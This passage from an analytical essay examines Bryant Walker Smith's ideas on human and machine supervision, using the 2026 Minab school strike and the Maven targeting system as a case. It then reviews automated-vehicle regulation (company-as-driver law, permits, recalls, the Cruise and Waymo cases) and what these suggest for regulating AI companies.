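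Reliance could also mislead the people who judge the lock. It blocks 45 unlawful attacks when soldiers are careful and 270 when they are careless. A commander who looked only at the number of blocked attacks would conclude that the lock had become far more valuable, even though six times as many unlawful attacks were getting past it.

### Supervision in both directions

Drivers rely on automation too, especially in what Smith calls the "mushy middle", where the human and the system share the driving. One response has been to design cars that check whether the driver is still alert, so that the human and the machine supervise each other. Smith suggested that advanced weapons might use similar dual supervision, in which the machine's control matters as much as the human's.

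Cars check that the driver is paying attention with sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel, or cameras that follow the driver's eyes. If the driver stops paying attention, the car warns them and may eventually slow down or switch off the assistance. These checks can be too weak. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot system, after the road safety regulator found that the system's controls might not prevent misuse. A few months later, after more crashes, the regulator began investigating whether the stronger warnings were enough.

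A weapon system could likewise require an operator to open the latest satellite image before approving a strike, or refuse an approval that came two seconds after the file appeared. But it is much easier for a machine to confirm that the operator opened the image than that she understood it.

A person who is kept alert may still lack what she needs to make a decision, and so have only what Smith's slides call "spurious authority". An officer who has to approve each strike may have too little time to read the file, too little expertise to question a sensor reading, or no access to the information that would change her mind. The screen may present the site as a confirmed target rather than as one she has to confirm. And if the last hundred recommendations were correct, she may rely on the next one without really checking it. In each case she has formal authority, but it does little to prevent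 a mistake.

The slides refer to a 1978 report on undersea robots in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing decisions between a human and a computer. Such a scale helps describe who has to approve what, but an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike could be at the same level as one with an hour.

### The whole system, and the school in Minab

Smith writes at the end of the article that the "fundamental functional question" is whether a modern military committed to humanitarian law can remain robust when human or machine elements fail. He treats two other questions as secondary: whether a particular element is human or machine, and how any two elements relate, including which controls the other.

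The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a hard test of this idea. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school. In a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 deaths.

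US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and generated attack plans. With its help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

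The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so the available account comes from officials who spoke to journalists. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls dividing the school from the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. At least some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. Officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

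A machine even supervised the humans to some extent. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

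These alerts only advised people, like a car that beeps when the driver speeds. A restrictive system would have withheld the target until someone had checked it again. It would also have delayed strikes on many valid targets, and commanders value surprise on the first day of a war. But buildings don't move, so a delay would usually have done much less harm than preventing a soldier under fire from shooting.

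If these accounts are right, the system failed Smith's test. One stale record should not be enough to destroy a school, because later reviews are meant to catch such errors. They missed this one partly because they were not independent of the record. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor report from March, that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new images with old ones. A second check adds little if it depends on the same mistaken information as the first, as when the same farmer's tool fools both the soldier and the lock.

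A check against a different source might have worked better. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a human to review. Albergotti reports that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. This supports both Smith's first argument and his last, because the missing safeguard was a machine that would have interrupted people about to make a mistake.

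### Blame for humans and blame for AI

Reports disagree about the AI's role. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the human analysts. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, and was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude, which worked with Maven, "does not directly create targets". Later reports of the Pentagon's findings put more of the blame on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting, outdated intelligence and stale satellite images all contributed to the strike.

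The system as a whole could have failed even if the software worked properly. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. Operators who lack the time to review a target have only spurious authority over it. The pace of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, although that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, since many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets beforehand.

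It is not publicly established whether Maven recommended the school's site or only passed it along from an older list. It is also unclear who dismissed the alerts, how long the final reviewers looked at the file, and whether anyone asked for the automated image comparison that Albergotti describes as common practice when reviewers notice an anomaly. Airwars reports that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that US Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

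These gaps matter more than Smith's closing claim might suggest. Whether a human or a machine failed may be secondary in judging whether the system was robust, but repairing the system requires knowing which one failed. If the reviewers trusted an AI recommendation too much, the military should change how it presents recommendations and how much time reviewers get. If nobody updated the database, a faster or better AI that reads it will repeat the error.

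One terrible mistake also can't show whether AI made such mistakes more common. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. The ship's combat system had recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools can't know whether they help. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

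Lewis's point extends the test from surviving a failure to learning from one. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, complains that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Aviation does much better. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane for well over a year. A military can't easily stop using its targeting software in the middle of a war, but it could suspend strikes that rely on old records until someone has checked those records.

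### Who answers for a system

Looking at the whole system can obscure individual responsibility. After Minab, the analysts could say that they noticed the changes, the database managers that nobody told them, the reviewers that the file looked sound, and the programmers that the software did what they intended, and all of them might be telling the truth. Smith warns in his slides, in the context of driving, that "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible". His later answer for automated vehicles is to hold a company responsible, but holding a military responsible only as an institution may leave nobody with a personal reason to heed an alert.

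Smith saw part of this problem. He wrote that attention to the whole system may demand "a more robust conception of command responsibility" and extending it to what machines do, but he left the subject out of the article. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

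This rule would be hard to extend to machines because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the intent that most war crimes require. An honest mistake by a human subordinate may not be a crime either, so the rule might not cover a commander whose careless procedures made a strike like Minab likely. Lawmakers could create a separate duty to maintain careful procedures and punish serious neglect of it, whether or not a subordinate committed a crime.

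They would then face the distinction between act and omission, which Smith called "potentially vexing" and treated as part of his subject. Dropping a cluster munition is an act. If its sensor then fails to exclude a school bus, one can attribute the deaths to the pilot's act or to the machine's failure to prevent them. An official who dismisses an alert about old intelligence acts by clicking a button, but his failure to check the intelligence is what matters. A military could avoid some of this difficulty by naming in advance the person who must re-verify each old record, and by requiring anyone who overrides an alert to sign for it. That would keep a person answerable for each safeguard without implying that any one of them controlled the whole system.

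## Licences, traffic rules and enforcement for automated drivers and their makers

Smith's 2016 article does not discuss driving licences, traffic tickets or the regulation of carmakers. He covers these in other works, chiefly a model law from 2019, an article on robotaxis, and his evidence to the US Senate in February 2026. In those works, he explains that he would hold a company responsible for an automated vehicle because he regards the company as the driver.

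In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), Smith told senators that companies drive the automated vehicles they develop and deploy, through machine and human agents, so the vehicles are not really "driverless". The machine agent is the automated driving system, and the human agents include remote assistants, who may talk to passengers or firefighters or suggest a path for a stuck car. Smith and Matthew Wansley report in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that in late 2023 one company's cars needed such help every four to five miles. It may be hard to establish whether the software or an assistant caused a particular mistake, but in Smith's view the police already know to hold the company responsible.

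### The company as legal driver

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) puts this idea into legal form. The commission writes model laws that US states can adopt, and Smith helped draft this one as its reporter.

Under the act, a company declares to the state that it is an "automated driving provider". To qualify, it must have played a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, submitted a safety self-assessment to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA), or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. It must also state, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its vehicles can obey the state's rules of the road. The state can investigate these statements, and the company has the burden of proving them.

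A state may register an automated vehicle only if a provider has vouched for it. This gives companies a reason to act as providers, since few people would buy a car they couldn't legally use. A provider that has vouched for a vehicle counts as its only driver while the automated driving system is in use.

Under the act, automated operation lasts until a human deliberately ends it, so the company is still the driver if the software fails. According to the commission's comments, a court might treat the company as driving even after someone grabs the wheel to escape a danger that the system caused. A company would therefore find it hard to avoid responsibility by handing over control a second before a crash, when the human would have control only in name.

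The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes most of the act but objects in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* that the qualifications for providers unnecessarily limit who can own and manage fleets. A taxi firm that only bought finished vehicles might not qualify as a provider, but it could still own and register the vehicles if the developer vouched for them. It also makes sense for the legal driver to be a company that understands the software.

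### Permits, traffic rules and tickets

States license human drivers after a short test, which works fairly well because an examiner can assume that the applicant sees and understands the world much as other people do. The examiner would learn much less about software from such a test, because software may handle ordinary traffic perfectly and still drive into a flooded road.

The model law does not require a provider to hold a driving licence, but the state can refuse to recognise the provider. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Arizona mainly asks for a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the company meets the state's requirements. Smith formally consults for California, so he is not a neutral observer of these differences.

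Regulators cannot establish before granting a permit how often an automated driving system will kill someone. The United States has about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles of driving, and Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had driven about 200 million miles by February 2026. At the national rate, that distance would produce an average of 2.7 fatal crashes, with a 7% chance of none. So even if Waymo's cars had had no fatal crashes, this would have been only moderately good evidence that they killed fewer people than human drivers. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Waymo's researchers found that its cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries or airbags than human drivers in comparable conditions, and Smith and Wansley accept the direction of this result for routine driving.

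Vehicles must obey much the same state and local traffic rules whether a human or software drives them. But a company whose software rolls through stop signs has adopted that behaviour as a policy for every car that uses the software, which goes further than one driver's bad habit. Tesla recalled software in 2022 for this behaviour. Traffic rules are weakest in situations they leave to common sense. Companies have to anticipate these situations, which human drivers can often work out on the spot.

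Police enforce traffic rules with tickets, and Arizona's law lets them cite the company. California's law long gave police no explicit way to enforce traffic rules against a car without a safety driver. Under a 2024 statute, they can now send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The statute also provides for emergency geofencing, according to Asperin's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026). Smith's 2016 article had suggested the same kind of virtual boundary for weapons.

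A newer California law lets local authorities penalise companies up to $10,000 when their vehicles obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). That would hurt most human drivers, but Waymo was providing over 400,000 trips a week early in the year. If each trip brought in $20, the company would take in $10,000 every 13 minutes. Such penalties will matter more if regulators also count them when deciding whether a company keeps its permit. Other states are still experimenting, and in September DeGeurin's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026) described police and states as still figuring out how to punish the companies.

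### Taking a driver off the road

A state can restrict a company's automated cars, much as it can suspend a dangerous driver's licence. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing the traffic behind them, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries.

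The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways by modifying its deployment permit, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the second such halt in California that year. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

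Suspending a company's permit can stop a whole fleet at once, which makes it more powerful than suspending one person's licence, but harder to do once people depend on the fleet. California's restriction avoided part of this problem by covering only freeways. City officials may also want this power, which belongs to the state. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials called for more control over how the vehicles operate.

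### Recalls, lawsuits and data

NHTSA can seek a recall of defective driving software, a remedy that doesn't exist for human drivers. The company may then be able to fix every car with an update over the internet. Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars hit a pickup truck that was being towed and another hit a telephone pole.

NHTSA's power may grow as cars become automated. A car's design isn't defective just because a person drives it on bald tyres, but Smith points out that an automated driving system that will drive on them could be defective under federal law. However, recalls usually follow a failure, and the agency negotiates them with companies that know far more about the software. The agency's small size makes this harder. Smith told senators that the workers in a single McDonald's restaurant would easily outnumber its automated driving team.

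Victims can sue both human drivers and companies, but they may get little from either. A human driver may be unable to pay, since South Carolina, for example, requires only $25,000 of insurance for a single injury. California requires an automated driving company to show that it could pay a $5 million judgment, but the company's contracts may require customers to take disputes to private arbitration.

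In 2019, a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance system ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. According to Smith, the victims' side could sue only because the victims weren't Tesla customers. For years, Tesla said it did not have key data about the crash. An independent expert then recovered the data from the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its servers. In February 2026, a judge upheld the jury's verdict, which included $200 million in punitive damages.

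The human was legally the driver in that case because the system only assisted. But the jury could not have properly assessed Tesla's part in the crash without data that the company controlled. Companies must disclose some data of this kind. NHTSA has required them to report crashes since 2021 and publishes the reports with redactions, but in 2025 it narrowed the rule to exclude some minor crashes. California requires companies to report miles and crashes during testing, but had no such requirement for deployed vehicles when Smith and Wansley described its rules.

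These duties fail when a company misleads the regulator. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators and journalists that another driver had hit her first, but did not mention the dragging. When the DMV learned of it, it suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the vehicles unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a criminal fine over a false report, and General Motors closed its robotaxi business in December 2024.

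### Trustworthiness as evidence of safety

Smith concludes from such cases that the best proxy for the safety of an automated vehicle is the trustworthiness of the company behind it. Regulators can't observe the millions of miles of driving that would directly establish safety, but they can see whether a company is honest about its evidence. His slides for *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company* list early warning signs, including exaggerated claims, misrepresented evidence and forced confidential settlements. A trustworthy company explains why it believes its system is reasonably safe, admits failures, and compensates the people it harms.

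Smith also describes safety as "a marriage, not a wedding". Cars stay on the road for decades and may outlast the company that made them. A safety case, the developer's documented argument that its system is reasonably safe, therefore needs regular updates and people who will challenge it.

Trustworthiness is a useful proxy, but an honest company can still be badly prepared. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock because its remote assistants couldn't keep up with the cars' requests for help. A federal advisory committee that Smith vice-chaired had warned about this problem a year earlier. Smith credits Waymo with explaining publicly what went wrong and what it was changing, but he thinks it still underestimated how much worse a large earthquake or a regional power cut would be.

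Companies don't always learn from each other's failures. After the Cruise crash, Smith assumed that every developer would make sure its cars could detect what was underneath them. Waymo's cars later killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggested Waymo had not done so. A regulator that relied on companies' candour would probably have caught Cruise, but would also have needed to test Waymo's emergency plans.

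### If every violation could be detected

Automated vehicles can record their own driving and much of what happens around them. In *Ideal Enforcement* (2024), Smith, Jeffrey Michael and Johnathon Ehsani use traffic law to examine how automation and private monitoring could greatly increase enforcement. They propose principles for an alternative, according to the summary in Smith's *Publications*.

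An invented example shows why more detection would force legislators to reconsider the rules themselves. Suppose someone breaks the speed limit five times a day, the fine is $200, and the police catch one violation in 5,000. The driver pays about $73 a year on average. If the police caught every violation, the driver would owe $365,000 a year. The legislature would have to lower the fines, raise some speed limits, or decide which violations are dangerous enough to punish.

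Complete detection would be easier to impose on companies, since one software update can correct a whole fleet. But robotaxi cameras also record pedestrians and other drivers without their consent. Smith warned senators that automated driving could give a few companies, or the governments whose favour they want, vast power over everyday life. Governments can already obtain data from companies that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Some automated driving companies have said they don't automatically hand over data, but Smith wants the law, rather than company policy, to provide this protection.

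### A few fleets or millions of drivers

Smith and Wansley argue that a few robotaxi companies may be easier to regulate than many individual drivers. Fleet owners can cope with more complicated rules, and legislatures can burden them without angering tens of millions of motorists. Governments have similarly required speed limiters for trucks and scooters more readily than for private cars. Smith and Wansley therefore see robotaxis as a chance to introduce policies, such as charging for congestion and pollution, that voters might reject for their own cars.

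Smith and Wansley think the opportunity may be brief. In many places, Uber and Lyft built a large customer base before governments settled the rules, then used those customers to lobby state legislators, often to override cities. A robotaxi company that dominated a city's transport could be harder to regulate than the drivers it replaced. Partly for this reason, Smith and Wansley recommend policies that encourage competition.

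Strict rules for robotaxis alone could also do harm by pushing people back into ordinary cars. Robotaxis are the easiest drivers to regulate, but they may need regulation least if they turn out to be much safer. Smith and Wansley would prefer to make all forms of transport pay for the harm they cause, and would single out robotaxis only if broader rules were impossible.

### The case for one national rule

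Whether states can keep using these powers depends partly on Congress. In late February 2026, the House was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to prepare safety cases and pre-empt, or override, some state laws on automated driving. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Supporters of pre-emption hope it will bring certainty, improve safety and strengthen American companies, and some speakers at the Senate hearing linked it to competition with China. Supporters have a good argument. In the United States, the federal government has mainly regulated vehicle design and states have regulated drivers, but an automated vehicle's driver is largely part of its design. If every state could demand different software, a car might have to switch software each time it crossed a state border, and small companies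 would struggle most with the cost.

Smith's claim that companies are drivers supports state regulation, because states have traditionally regulated drivers. He argues that states can order unsafe vehicles and drivers off the road, and that letting communities set their own rules relieves public pressure that might otherwise build up. He also notes that current Chinese law requires a company to negotiate with each city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver, which weakens the argument that America needs a single national rule to compete.

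Smith also does not expect pre-emption to bring certainty. In his answers to senators, he listed a dozen questions that the bill's wording leaves open, including whether a state could require an automated driving company, its system or its vehicles to hold the equivalent of a driving licence, and whether it could demand basic manual controls so that firefighters can move a disabled robotaxi. Courts have ruled unexpectedly before. The Supreme Court held that a crash victim could not sue over a missing airbag when federal rules let carmakers choose an automatic seatbelt instead. It later allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt, although federal rules had also given carmakers a choice in that case.

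The model law offers a compromise in which states adopt similar rules and recognise each other's providers. States keep the power to remove an unsafe driver, but the rules are uniform only among states that adopt the law. A federal minimum standard that let states set stricter rules would protect safety more reliably, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

### From car companies to AI companies

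Smith told senators that automated vehicles are "an especially visible part" of a wider debate about AI. He expects people to focus many of their hopes and fears about AI on these vehicles, because almost everyone encounters cars nearly every day. In his 2023 slides, *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, he asks whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger, and whether the law should focus on the technology or the company. He calls power "the key question" and suggests that centralisation may matter more than automation.

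Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also focuses on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

A risk assessment resembles a safety case, and the power to block training resembles the DMV's power to refuse a permit. But Amodei's proposal would allow intervention earlier, while a company is still building the system. That makes sense if a single failure could be catastrophic, since regulators could not wait to learn from an AI equivalent of the Cruise crash. With evaluators inside, a company would also find it harder to hide evidence as Cruise did. Smith adds more about what should happen after deployment,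 including candour about failures and a fair remedy for victims. By his standard, a company shows it is trustworthy through its behaviour, so Amodei's support for regulation is not itself evidence that Anthropic is trustworthy.

An AI company is most like a driver when it runs a model on its own servers, where it can monitor the model, update it or switch it off. Even then, it is less clear that the company alone is "driving", because an AI user may choose the task, supply the data and act on the answer, while a robotaxi passenger only chooses a destination. No equivalent of the traffic code covers everything that a general-purpose model can do, so a company also could not simply vouch that its model obeys the rules.

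The analogy is weakest for openly released AI models. A state can refuse to register a car until a company vouches for it, but people who download an AI model can run it on their own computers, modify it and share it without registering anything, and the developer can't update or recall every copy. The law could treat whoever runs the AI model as its driver, much as the model law lets a firm that converts ordinary cars into robotaxis become their provider. That might work for a business that serves millions of people from a data centre. But with thousands of anonymous users, regulators would again face the difficulty of regulating many scattered drivers, which Smith and Wansley hope robotaxi fleets will reduce.
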